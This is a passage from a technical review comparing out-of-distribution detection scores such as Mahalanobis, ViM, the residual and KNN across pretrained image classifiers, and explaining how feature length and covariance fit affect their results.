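| miil | 84.3% | 35.0% | 45.0% | 37.8% | 47.1% | 30.4% |
| CLIP | 86.2% | 37.7% | 35.6% | 35.5% | 43.2% | 28.1% |
| augreg2 | 85.1% | 45.9% | 47.5% | 53.9% | 54.2% | 38.2% |

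Mahalanobis is the best of the five scores on augreg and the worst on the last three networks in the table. KNN is the worst on augreg by more than 20 points, but it beats energy on the CLIP network.

The augreg and augreg2 models started from the same ImageNet-21K checkpoint and differ only in fine-tuning, which used different learning rates and augmentation. The augreg2 version is 0.6 points more accurate, but its FPR95 is more than twice as high with Mahalanobis and about twice as high with ViM. Adding the residual to the energy lowers FPR95 by 6.8 points on augreg but raises it by 8.0 on augreg2. A description such as "a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K" therefore isn't enough to choose a score, and anyone who fine-tunes a network again should repeat the comparison.

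Across the five networks, the FPR95 of normalised Mahalanobis ranges over 10.7 points, compared with 28.5 for the plain version. Scaling the features to length one makes Mahalanobis worse on only two of the 28 transformers compared, the base and large augreg ViTs with ImageNet-21K pretraining. Müller and Hein link this to the unusually even feature lengths of those two models.

The results also help explain an earlier finding on NINCO. Bitterwolf and colleagues got their best results with Mahalanobis on an augreg ViT, while DeiT and Swin networks with comparable classification performance did worse. If they had tested only augreg models, Mahalanobis would have looked like the natural choice for all pretrained transformers.

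### Which scores lead across transformers

Mahalanobis has a better FPR95 than energy on 18 of the 28 transformers, and ViM does on 21. Energy beats Mahalanobis on the other ten, all of which had pretraining beyond ImageNet-1K, including both pretrained SwinV2 models and the three CLIP models.

This count depends on the metric, as in the 2022 results for Swin. Mahalanobis has the higher AUROC on six of those ten networks. For the pretrained SwinV2-B, its AUROC is 90.6% against 87.0% for energy, but energy has the better FPR95, at 35.5% against 41.6%.

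Relative Mahalanobis works well on transformers trained only on ImageNet-1K. Its FPR95 is 0.9 to 3.7 points lower than that of plain Mahalanobis on all seven DeiT3, SwinV2 and ViT models trained this way. On five of the seven, it also beats maximum softmax probability, energy, KNN and ViM. ViM leads on the other two, the small and base DeiT3 models.

Pretraining can reverse the ranking of the two Mahalanobis scores. The relative score is 3.7 to 6.3 points worse than the plain one on all four augreg ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but 4.7 points better on the pretrained SwinV2-B and 7.2 points better on augreg2. Subtracting the distance under the all-class Gaussian is therefore most useful where the plain distance works poorly.

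The detection scores perform more similarly on the strongest networks. The large EVA02 model has an accuracy of 90.1% and the best average FPR95 in the comparison, 17.7% with normalised Mahalanobis. On the same model, ViM reaches 18.0%, plain Mahalanobis 19.7%, energy 22.6% and the maximum softmax probability 27.0%. Even 27.0% is better than most combinations of network and score achieve, so a better network can matter more than a better detector. The choice of score matters more for someone who can't change the network.

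### Learning rate and weight decay

Müller and Hein's earlier study, *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, examined the effects of training more systematically. They tested 296 ViTs from two public collections. The 222 networks in the first collection were pretrained on labelled images from ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. The other 74 started from CLIP. Training settings in the first collection vary over a grid, so one can compare networks that differ in only one setting.

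The OOD images came from NINCO and 17 sets of synthetic images, such as noise and plain colours, which Bitterwolf and colleagues call unit tests. A detector should reject nearly all the synthetic images, since they look nothing like ImageNet photographs.

For networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, classification accuracy correlates strongly with the maximum logit's performance on NINCO (rank correlation 0.88). Mahalanobis can reach a lower FPR95 than the maximum logit on these networks, and relative Mahalanobis is slightly better still. But without ImageNet-21K pretraining, ViM and KNN don't have the advantage over logit scores that feature-based methods have with it. The two matching ViTs in the 2025 comparison show the same pattern. On the base-size augreg ViT without ImageNet-21K, Mahalanobis has an FPR95 of 62.9% on NINCO, while energy has 71.7%, ViM 73.5% and KNN 77.6%.

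The detailed results for ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-21K pretraining cover 27 checkpoints, each fine-tuned at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.03. Mahalanobis beats the maximum logit on NINCO for all 54 resulting networks. Its FPR95 ranges from 28.5% to 52.3%, compared with 43.3% to 61.7% for the maximum logit. However, all the networks come from one family of training recipes, and the augreg2, SwinV2 and CLIP results show that the advantage doesn't extend to every pretrained transformer.

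The lower learning rate gives Mahalanobis a better result on NINCO for 25 of the 27 checkpoints, usually by a few points. The synthetic images show a much larger effect:

| Weight decay in pretraining | Fine-tuning rate | Checkpoints | Mahalanobis FPR95 on synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 14 | 0–1.0% |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 13 | 0–1.0% for five, 18.6–57.0% for eight |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 14 | 27.5–83.1% |
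| 0.03 | 0.03 | 13 | 32.1–77.7% |

Weight decay pulls the network's weights towards zero during training. With the Mahalanobis score, all 14 checkpoints with the larger weight decay reject nearly all the synthetic images after gentle fine-tuning, but none does after fine-tuning at the higher learning rate. The maximum logit accepts at most 2.3% of these images under any setting, so the failure is specific to how Mahalanobis uses the features.

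ImageNet accuracy does not reveal this failure. One network fine-tuned at the higher rate has 84.5% accuracy, tied for the highest of the 54 networks, but with Mahalanobis it accepts 58.5% of the synthetic images. Another network with the same accuracy, fine-tuned at the lower rate from a different checkpoint, accepts 0.0%.

Müller and Hein suggest that large weight decay gives the features a helpful structure during pretraining and that a small learning rate preserves it. Their Mahalanobis results from before fine-tuning allow a partial check. On NINCO, checkpoints with the larger weight decay already have a lower average FPR95 at that stage, 51.1% compared with 70.2% for the others.

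The second part of the explanation fits the results less well. Fine-tuning improves Mahalanobis on NINCO for every checkpoint, sometimes by a large margin. One checkpoint's FPR95 falls from 86.7% to 34.9% at the lower learning rate. On the synthetic images, every checkpoint has an FPR95 of at least 46.3% before fine-tuning, including those that reject almost all of these images afterward. Gentle fine-tuning must therefore create some of the structure that Mahalanobis needs, as well as preserve good existing structure.

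For ViTs that will be used with Mahalanobis, the study recommends pretraining on ImageNet-21K with the larger weight decay (0.1), choosing the checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out pretraining images, and fine-tuning at the lower learning rate (0.01). Among networks trained with these two settings, higher pretraining accuracy goes with lower FPR95 on NINCO (rank correlation −0.72). The recommendation is based on two values of each setting on one kind of network, so the preferred values may not carry over to other training recipes.

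### Pretraining on images and captions

On the CLIP networks in the 2024 study, by contrast, Mahalanobis and other feature-based scores did not improve on logit scores, and their FPR95 was commonly above 90%. The maximum logit and ReAct worked best. Some of these networks are "model soups", which average the weights of several fine-tuned copies. Averaging did not consistently improve OOD detection, and ViM and KNN failed completely on the soups.

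Müller and Hein propose that the cause is CLIP's training objective. It compares images and captions by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two feature vectors, whereas a Gaussian model of the features is also sensitive to their lengths. The 2025 results fit this idea, because scaling the features to length one lowers Mahalanobis's FPR95 on the CLIP ViT-B/16 from 43.2% to 28.1%. But SwinV2-B improves by almost the same amount, so the effect isn't specific to CLIP.

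Plain Mahalanobis also works much better on the three CLIP networks in the 2025 comparison than on those in the earlier study. The extra training stage on about 12,000 labelled classes may be the reason, but the model sizes and fine-tuning recipes also differ. On the two larger networks, ViT-L14 and ViT-H14, ViM has FPR95s of 21.5% and 22.3%, about four points lower than energy. These are also at least three points lower than any score's result on CLIP ViT-B/16. A poor result on one CLIP network is therefore weak evidence against using the residual on another.

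The same comparison includes a network pretrained with SigLIP, another method that learns from images and captions. Its accuracy is 89.4%, higher than that of any CLIP network tested, but its FPR95 is 45.5% with the maximum softmax probability and 47.1% with energy. Scores that use the features lower the FPR95 to 30.6% with ViM, 28.8% with Mahalanobis and 28.7% with KNN. KNN is therefore 18.4 points better than energy on this network, although it is 4.7 points worse than energy on the CLIP ViT-L14.

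## Near, far and synthetic test images

The ranking of scores also changes with the test images, even on a single network. On BiT, the residual and KL matching have almost the same average AUROC, but they do well on different images. The table lists the AUROC and the average length of the residual for each of Wang and colleagues' OOD sets.

| | Textures | ImageNet-O | OpenImage-O | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
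| Average residual length | 8.16 | 5.16 | 5.04 | 4.65 |
| Residual | 97.66% | 81.57% | 80.58% | 76.76% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.33% | 80.37% | 83.10% | 85.70% |
| KL matching | 86.92% | 65.68% | 88.96% | 92.95% |
| Energy | 81.09% | 63.59% | 84.77% | 84.47% |
| ViM | 98.92% | 83.87% | 91.54% | 89.30% |

The residual leads KL matching by 10.7 points on Textures and trails it by 16.2 on iNaturalist. Its AUROC falls from left to right, in the same order as the average residual length. The score is the residual length, so this pattern is close to a restatement of the result and doesn't explain why textures have long residuals.

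NuSA, an older score, uses only the angle between a feature vector and the directions that can affect the logits. It reaches 95.50% on Textures with BiT, which suggests that much of what distinguishes textures in this network lies in directions that don't affect the logits, so no logit score can use it.

Wang and colleagues attribute the residual's poor result on iNaturalist's plant photographs to its lack of class information. The Mahalanobis results fit this explanation. Mahalanobis uses class means, and it beats the residual by 8.9 points on iNaturalist but not on Textures. But the two scores also weight directions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of class information.

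Results on the other networks show that the explanation is incomplete. On all three convolutional networks, the residual beats KL matching on Textures and loses to it on iNaturalist. On all three transformers, the residual beats KL matching on iNaturalist, by 0.8 points on DeiT, 1.7 on the ViT and 4.1 on Swin, and its AUROC is higher on iNaturalist than on Textures. The plants are therefore hard for a score without class information on these convolutional networks, but not on every network.

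A residual score that is weak alone can still help when combined with another score. On iNaturalist with BiT, the residual alone is 7.7 points worse than energy, but adding it to the energy raises the AUROC by 4.8 points.

### Textures that show an ImageNet object

The residual's FPR95 on Textures looks too low. Wang and colleagues removed four texture categories, including "bubbly" and "honeycombed", that overlap with ImageNet classes, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that about 20% of the remaining images still show an object from a training class. A detector that treated those images like ordinary ID images would have an FPR95 of at least 19%.

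On BiT, the FPR95 on Textures is 14.05% for Mahalanobis, 11.16% for the residual and 4.69% for ViM. The residual could therefore accept at most 56% of the contaminated images, even if it rejected every genuine OOD texture. For ViM, the limit is 23%. The contamination rate comes from a sample of at most 400 images, so the FPR95 floor could be about four points lower, but all three FPR95 values would still be below it.

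These scores may reject images dominated by a repeated pattern, whatever the images show. If so, the benchmark would count rejecting a close-up of a zebra's stripes as a success, even though the correct label, "zebra", is an ImageNet class. For someone whose ordinary images include many close-ups, such rejections would be false alarms.

Alternatively, the objects in these images may be so small, cropped or unusual that any detector would reject many of them. Neither study reports the residual separately for the clean and contaminated images, which would be the direct way to check.

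### Why new classes of a familiar kind are hard

A class-blind score such as the residual only measures how well a feature vector fits the subspace shared by all the training classes. An unfamiliar seal shares fur, flippers and whiskers with animals in the training set, so its feature vector can be an unusual combination of familiar directions. The residual discards the coordinates that would show the combination is unusual, as it did for the point halfway between two classes in the earlier three-dimensional example.

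The table shows how much this can matter for the SwinV2-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K. It gives the FPR95 that Müller and Hein measured on each test set. NINCO and SSB-hard are the near-OOD sets.

| Score | NINCO | SSB-hard | Textures | OpenImage-O | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 38.3% | 47.8% | 50.9% | 26.3% | 13.9% |
| ViM | 50.4% | 75.7% | 35.4% | 15.4% | 1.7% |
| KNN | 57.2% | 82.3% | 35.4% | 18.5% | 6.8% |
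| Mahalanobis | 58.2% | 81.4% | 41.5% | 23.2% | 3.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 48.2% | 74.0% | 39.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Normalised Mahalanobis | 31.3% | 62.0% | 28.7% | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Adding the residual to the energy, as ViM does, lowers FPR95 by 11 to 16 points on each far-OOD set but raises it by 12.1 points on NINCO and 27.9 on SSB-hard. Heavy contamination makes the SSB-hard result difficult to interpret, but FPR95 also rises on the clean NINCO images.

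A lack of class information can't be the only cause, because Mahalanobis uses the class labels and does even worse on the near-OOD sets. KNN also does worse there, and both methods use the position of a feature vector relative to the training data. The reversal also depends on the network. On the pretrained ConvNeXtV2-B, ViM has a lower FPR95 than energy on NINCO (26.9% against 30.1%), and the two are level on SSB-hard.

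Some near-OOD classes are hard to detect even with a well-matched network and score. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that their best combination, the pretrained ViT with Mahalanobis, accepts as in-distribution 91% of images of cat-faced spiders, which the classifier often confuses with barn spiders. It also accepts 73% of images of chicken quesadillas, which the classifier often labels as burritos, and 69% of images of spaghetti bolognese, which the classifier often labels as carbonara.

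The images can contain enough information to tell such classes apart. This detector accepts almost all the Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution, and the classifier often labels them as sea lions. But a ViT with the ImageNet-21K classes labels 92% of them as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions. Training a classifier on 1,000 classes does not require it to distinguish these two animals. If it maps them to the same region of feature space, no score computed from those features can separate them.

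### The case for relative Mahalanobis

Ren and colleagues designed the relative Mahalanobis score for near-OOD images, to remove the variation these images share with ID images. They also tested it on users' requests to a dialogue system and on genomic sequences. The largest gain over the plain Mahalanobis score, up to 15 points of AUROC, was on the genomic data.

Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, offer a second justification. They start from a Dirichlet process mixture model, a statistical model that always leaves some probability for a class that has not appeared yet. In their version, every class is a Gaussian with the same covariance, and the class means come from a wider Gaussian. The wider Gaussian also describes where an unseen class might lie. For a new feature vector $x$, the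 model compares two explanations, a known class and a new one, and the logarithm of the odds is approximately

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{new class} \mid x)}{P(\text{known class} \mid x)} \approx \tfrac12\, S_{\text{rel}}(x) + \text{constant}.$$

The approximation requires many training images per class, and the class means must be far apart compared with the variation within a class. It can also be off by up to the logarithm of the number of classes, because the model adds up the evidence for all known classes while the relative score uses only the best one.

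In this model, an OOD input comes from a new class drawn from the same population as the known classes. This describes near-OOD images well, but it describes blank or random images poorly because they may be improbable under both explanations. If the argument carries over to real features, the subtraction should help more on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones. The OpenOOD results of Linderman and colleagues show this pattern. Each cell gives the AUROC of the plain score, then that of the relative score.

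| ID data and network | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.41 → 89.83% | 90.15 → 92.42% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 58.86 → 80.17% | 69.29 → 82.97% |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 | 78.97 → 80.03% | 92.57 → 92.59% |

The gain is larger on near-OOD images in every row, although it is small on the ViT. OpenOOD's own ResNet-50 results show the same difference on ImageNet-1K, with gains of 21.6 points on near-OOD and 12.1 on far-OOD images. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also reports weak near-OOD results for plain Mahalanobis on a ResNet-18. Its covariance adjustment improves both the plain and relative scores. All of these studies use OpenOOD's test sets, so their results are not fully independent.

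On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that relative Mahalanobis works well with every model they tested and is the best method, or close to it, on most of them. Only relative Mahalanobis and scores based on cosine similarity beat the maximum softmax probability fairly consistently.

Results are more mixed on the 44 networks of Müller and Hein. Averaged over the five test sets, the relative score has a lower FPR95 than the plain score on 29 of the networks. The mean improvement is 0.7 points across the five sets but 4.6 points on NINCO alone. On the pretrained ConvNeXtV2-B, the relative score lowers FPR95 from 30.3% to 28.1% on NINCO but raises it by 0.6 to 2.8 points on each of the three far-OOD sets.

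The relative score does worst on the three ordinary ResNets, where its average FPR95 is 7 to 13 points higher. OpenOOD's ResNet-50 shows the opposite result, so it would be unsafe to recommend the relative score for ResNets in general.

Subtracting has little benefit once the features are scaled to length one. The plain and relative scores are then within about 0.3 points of each other on NINCO, averaged over the 44 networks. On all five test sets together, the relative score is 4.0 points worse.

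### A benchmark with three groups of shift

The division into near and far may be too coarse. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) divides OOD sets into near, mid and far groups and compares 22 scores on them. The scores include the residual, PCA reconstruction error, kernel PCA error, ViM, and plain and normalised Mahalanobis. They don't include KNN or relative Mahalanobis, so the results can't show whether relative Mahalanobis would perform best on near shifts.

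The experiments used a fine-tuned pretrained ViT and a VGG-13, an older and fairly small convolutional network, trained from scratch in three ways. One used the ordinary classification loss with an extra output for confidence. The other two, called DeVries and Deep Gamblers, changed the loss to train the network to estimate its own uncertainty. The four training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20, and Tiny ImageNet. The OOD images included scenes, house numbers and textures.

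To form the groups, they computed CLIP features for every image and measured four distances between each OOD set and the training set. Two compare overall feature distributions, one compares images with the average image of each class, and one compares images with text descriptions of the classes. A clustering algorithm then sorted the OOD sets into three groups. The grouping depends on the training data, so images of house numbers count as mid for the CIFAR datasets but far for Tiny ImageNet.

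This procedure avoids the circularity of OpenOOD's ImageNet groups, which reflect how well existing detectors perform. Three CLIP models also produce similar orderings for three of the four distances. But CLIP may not distinguish fine-grained classes well, and images with similar CLIP features are not necessarily the ones a particular classifier confuses. "Near" means only the closest sets in the study, so the group may be easier or harder than OpenOOD's near-OOD group.

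### Scoring by risk and coverage

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier rank scores by two measures of risk, and lower is better for both. In both measures, a system accepts images in order from most to least familiar, and coverage is the share of images accepted so far. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the share of accepted images that are errors, averaged over all levels of coverage. The area under the generalised risk–coverage curve (AUGRC) is the share of all images that are both accepted and errors, averaged in the same way.

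In their OOD tests, the ID images are only those that the classifier labels correctly, so every error is an accepted OOD image. If $\pi$ is the share of OOD images in the test, the definition then gives

$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{\pi^2}{2} + \pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC}).$$

On the same test images, AUGRC therefore ranks scores in the same order as AUROC. In the earlier example with ten ID and ten OOD images, score A has an AUROC of 96% and score B has 80%, so their AUGRCs are 0.135 and 0.175.

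AURC can rank scores differently because it divides the number of mistakes by the number of accepted images, which gives early mistakes more weight. Score B rates two OOD images as more familiar than any ID image, so its risk starts at 100%. Score A accepts eight ID images before its first mistake.

Leaving out misclassified ID images probably helps the maximum softmax probability and similar scores, which separate those images poorly from OOD ones. OpenOOD includes the misclassified images, so the same score can rank higher in this benchmark than in OpenOOD.

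### Which scores share first place

A small lead in an average may be due to chance, so the study tests which scores are tied for best. The Friedman test first checks whether the average ranks of the 22 scores differ more than chance would predict. Conover's test then compares the scores in pairs. The top group contains the best score and others that are statistically indistinguishable from it and from each other. The table lists the scores that appear most prominently in the top groups.

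| Shift | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Near | energy and maximum logit, often with NNGuide | mixed, including PCA error, ViM, pNML, NNGuide, maximum logit and normalised Mahalanobis |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD and energy | kernel PCA error for three of the four training sets |
| Far | CTM, fDBD and NNGuide | pNML, residual and ViM |

CTM measures the cosine similarity between a feature vector and a class mean. The score fDBD uses distances to the boundaries between classes, and NNGuide combines the energy score with similarity to nearby training features. Kernel PCA error is the reconstruction error after a non-linear transformation of the features. The pNML score depends on the classifier's uncertainty and on how much of the feature vector lies in directions where training features have little energy. It therefore shares some information with the residual, but the study groups it with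 the logit scores.

On VGG-13, logit scores tend to rank highest on near shifts and feature-based scores on far ones. Most of the leading feature-based scores use class means, class boundaries or neighbours. The residual and Mahalanobis scores are among the leaders on far shifts only with Deep Gamblers training, so a large shift alone does not make the residual a good choice.

The residual does much better on the ViT, where it is among the best methods on far shifts. In Wang and colleagues' ImageNet results, however, it trailed energy on a ViT for all four OOD sets. The number of classes may explain part of the difference. With at most 200 classes, a base-size ViT has at least 568 feature directions that don't affect the logits, but with 1,000 classes it may have none.

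VGG-13 also has few classes in this study, so the number of classes can't fully explain the difference. The ViT was pretrained and VGG-13 was not, so the benchmark can't separate the effects of architecture and pretraining. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier connect the difference to neural collapse, which is much weaker in their ViTs.

Merging mid and far shifts into one group hides some of these differences. For the ViT trained on CIFAR-100, eight scores tie for first in the far-OOD group of OpenOOD's two-way split. With three groups, kernel PCA error leads on mid shifts, and the residual and ViM lead on far shifts.

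The top groups are more reliable for identifying good scores than for ruling others out, because the pairwise tests don't correct for the large number of comparisons. A stricter test keeps every score already in a top group but can add others. Switching to FPR95 has a similar effect. The average group grows from 2.5 to 4.1 scores, and the original winner remains in the top group in 83% of the 48 combinations of training method, dataset and shift.

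The rankings may not carry over to ImageNet. Normalised Mahalanobis beats the plain version in 93% of the comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the ViT, but it rarely reaches a top group. In an additional test on ImageNet networks, however, it is the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other. The same clustering rule also yields only two groups of shift on ImageNet, so the separate mid group may be specific to the smaller datasets.

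### Black, white and grey images

Feature-based scores do not always improve with distance from the training data. The synthetic "unit tests" of Bitterwolf and colleagues show that these scores are often not at their best on images that look nothing like photographs. Each of the 17 tests has 400 images, and a detector fails a test if its FPR95 is above 10%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failures because an average can hide them. A detector that accepts every black image but rejects every image in the other 16 tests has a mean FPR95 of only 5.9%, yet it would be a poor choice for a camera whose lens might be covered.

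The table gives FPR95 for four of the tests. "Monochrome" images each have a single colour.

| Network and score | Black | White | Grey | Monochrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT with ImageNet-21K, ViM | 0.0% | 100.0% | 46.0% | 0.5% |
| ViT with ImageNet-21K, Mahalanobis | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt, ViM | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
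| ConvNeXt with ImageNet-21K, ViM | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.5% |
| ConvNeXt with ImageNet-21K, Mahalanobis | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 2.8% |

The maximum softmax probability rejects all the images in these four tests on all three networks. But on another synthetic test, it accepts 60.5% of the images with the ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K and 13.5% with the pretrained version.

Similar tests are worth running separately. With the Mahalanobis score, the pretrained ConvNeXt rejects nearly all monochrome images in random colours but accepts every black, white and grey one, a failure that a test with random colours alone would have missed.

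These failures are common among feature-based scores. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each fail more than one test on at least 21 of the 26 models in the study. The relative Mahalanobis results fit the idea that it suits new classes better than images unlike any class. Cosine similarity to the class means, which ignores the length of the feature vector, fails more than one test on only seven models.

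Ignoring the length of the feature vectors also eliminates the Mahalanobis score's failures in the examples that Müller and Hein highlight. The unnormalised score fails 5 of the 17 tests on a ConvNeXtV2, 10 on a SwinV2 and 14 on a ViT pretrained with CLIP. The normalised score fails none on these models, which suggests that the failures are caused by the short feature vectors that many plain images produce.

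## Feature length, covariance and class clustering as explanations

Plain images can pass as familiar because the Mahalanobis score depends on the length of a feature vector as well as its direction. Keep the direction of a feature $x$ fixed and multiply its length by $t$. The score becomes

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(tx) = \min_k \left( t^2\, x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x - 2t\, \mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}x + \mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k \right).$$

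As $t$ approaches zero, only the last term remains, which is the distance from the zero vector to the nearest class mean. If one class has a short mean, that distance is small, and very short features get low scores whatever their direction.

Suppose two classes have means (2, 0) and (0, 10) and a variance of 1 in each of two dimensions. A limit of about 6 on the squared distance to the nearer mean then accepts 95% of ID inputs. The detector rejects the point (0, −10), which has a squared distance of 104. It accepts (0, −1), which lies in the same direction from the origin, because the squared distance is only 5. If the first mean were (10, 0), the squared distance of (0, −1) would be 101 and the detector would reject it too.

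Müller and Hein found that average feature length differs greatly between classes in a SwinV2-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Images with short features got low Mahalanobis scores whether they were ID or OOD, and many OOD images had short features. Artificially lengthening the OOD features improved detection, and shortening them worsened it. Because only the length changed, this is causal evidence that length affects detection.

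Normalised Mahalanobis gives an idea of how much feature length matters on real images. With SwinV2-B on NINCO, normalisation lowers the FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3%, which is the same as the augreg ViT gets without it.

### Do the features fit the Gaussian model?

Under the Gaussian model, feature lengths should vary little within a class. For example, if 1,024 independent coordinates each have mean 0 and variance 1, the length averages about 32 with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Real coordinates have unequal variances, so Müller and Hein simulated features from SwinV2-B's fitted class means and covariance. The real lengths varied much more than the simulated ones, both within and between classes. On the augreg ViT, the real lengths varied roughly as the Gaussian model predicts.

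They also checked whether all classes share one covariance. They rescaled the space so that the shared covariance is the same in every direction, then measured the relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance along random directions. They averaged the square of this difference over directions and classes. The square root of this average, in brackets below, is a typical percentage difference.

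| Network | Original features | Features of length one |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, ImageNet-21K | 0.26 (51%) | 0.12 (35%) |
| DeiT3-B, ImageNet-21K | 0.24 (49%) | 0.15 (39%) |
| ViT-B/16 augreg, ImageNet-21K | 0.05 (22%) | 0.05 (22%) |

With about 1,281 training images per class, sampling error alone would give a value of only about 0.002, so even the augreg ViT departs measurably from the shared-covariance assumption.

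A poor covariance fit can concentrate false alarms in a few classes. At the 95% threshold, the original score rejected ID images from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and the normalised score rejected images from 728. If every image had the same 5% chance of rejection, a test set with 50 images per class would have at least one rejected image in about 920 classes. Normalisation spreads the false alarms more evenly, but they are still somewhat concentrated, perhaps because some classes contain more unusual images.

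Scaling the features to length one also made their distribution closer to Gaussian on SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B. Normalisation thus changes the lengths, the class variances and the shape of the distribution together. Its success shows that the combined change helps, but doesn't separate the effect of length from that of a better covariance fit. The artificial scaling experiment separates these effects better.

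### Averages over 44 networks

The table shows how much normalisation helps across architectures in Müller and Hein's ImageNet comparison, measured by average FPR95 over the five OpenOOD test sets.

| Score | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Normalised Mahalanobis | 34.9% |
| Normalised relative Mahalanobis | 38.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| ViM | 41.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| KNN | 48.9% |
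| Maximum logit | 49.0% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% |
| Energy | 53.0% |

Normalisation lowers the Mahalanobis score's average FPR95 by 7.6 points, and by 10.9 points on NINCO. The contrastive ResNet-50, on which the plain score fails almost completely, contributes 1.2 of the 7.6 points. The gain is still widespread, and the normalised score is the best of the sixteen scores on 30 of the 44 networks.

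Removing feature length can't be the only reason Mahalanobis succeeds, because KNN also uses features of length one and its average FPR95 is 14 points higher. Unlike KNN, Mahalanobis uses class means and adjusts for the variance in each direction, and either could account for the difference.

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) reported a smaller gain on 21 transformers. Normalisation lowered the average FPR95 from 40.4% to 37.6% and helped on 17 of them. ViM averaged 37.7%, about the same as normalised Mahalanobis, but was 6.5 points worse on NINCO.

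The absence of convolutional networks doesn't explain why ViM compares so much better here, because normalised Mahalanobis still leads ViM by 5.3 points on the 28 transformers in the larger comparison. The two studies use different sets of transformers and, apparently, different experimental details. For what seems to be the same augreg ViT, Janiak and colleagues report an accuracy of 78.5% and a Mahalanobis FPR95 of 35.7%, whereas Müller and Hein report 84.5% and 25.7%. Comparing scores within each study is therefore safer than comparing percentages between them.

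### The residual and ViM also depend on length

The residual has an even simpler dependence on length. Measure the feature from ViM's origin, so that $y = x-o$, and let $\theta$ be the angle between $y$ and the principal subspace. Then

$$S_{\text{res}}(x) = \lVert y-UU^\top y\rVert = \lVert y\rVert \sin\theta.$$

The residual scales with the length of $y$, so a very short $y$ has a residual near zero whatever its direction. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the residual has this weakness even if no class has a short mean. The length of $y$ is the feature's distance from $o$, which equals the ordinary feature length only when $o$ is zero. With mean-centred PCA, $o$ is the training mean, so a short feature can still have a large residual.

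ViM subtracts the log-sum-exp of the logits, which should make short features look less familiar because their logits are small, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. If all the logits are zero at $y=0$, the ViM score there is $-\ln C$ for $C$ classes. ViM scales the residual to match the average maximum logit on training images, so the average training score lies between $-\ln C$ and 0. ViM therefore treats a feature at its origin as at least as familiar as the average training image, which may help explain why it accepts so many plain synthetic images. The argument is only approximate for networks with more classes than features, because the origin $o$ may not make every logit zero.

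Dividing the residual by $\lVert y\rVert$ would leave $\sin\theta$, which does not depend on feature length. Neither Müller and Hein nor Janiak and colleagues report this score, since they apply normalisation to Mahalanobis scores. Fang and colleagues already compute PCA reconstruction error on features of length one, but isolating the benefit would require comparing the same residual with and without scaling on the same networks.

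A related score, NeCo, uses the share of a feature's length that lies inside the principal subspace. With the same subspace and centre, this share is $\cos\theta$, which ranks inputs the same way as a normalised residual. NeCo averages 46.0% FPR95 over the 44 networks, worse than ViM. However, this average doesn't test the ratio alone, because common versions of NeCo also multiply it by the maximum logit. On the contrastive ResNet-50, for example, NeCo has an FPR95 of 47.8%, close to the maximum logit's 48.4%.

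### Which covariance directions contain the signal?

Feature length is only part of the explanation, because the covariance determines how much each direction contributes to the Mahalanobis score. Janiak and colleagues recomputed the score using only the highest-variance directions, then only the lowest-variance ones. On a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K but not fine-tuned, the low-variance directions gave the best detection. For some other networks, a few high-variance directions were enough, while for others most of them were necessary.

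These results help explain why the residual works better on some networks than others. The residual keeps only directions with little total energy, so it should work best where those directions contain the signal. In Ren and colleagues' CIFAR experiment, however, the high-variance directions separated the images and the rest mostly added noise.

The relative score also behaves differently on networks without ImageNet-1K fine-tuning. Janiak and colleagues tested five such networks, using ImageNet-1K labels only to fit the detector. Subtracting the all-class distance lowered average FPR95 by 9 to 20 points on four. On the fifth, DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled images, it raised FPR95 from 33.8% to 41.4%.

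To predict which networks suit Mahalanobis, they combine two measurements of the ID features. The local intrinsic dimension, $m$, estimates how many directions the features fill within a small neighbourhood. If $r_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate for one feature is

$$m = -\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1},$$

with $k=50$, averaged over the dataset. The other measurement, $s$, is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the within-class variances, ordered from largest to smallest. A slope of −0.01 means that each direction has about 1% less variance than the one before. Across networks, a lower product $m|s|$ goes with better Mahalanobis detection.

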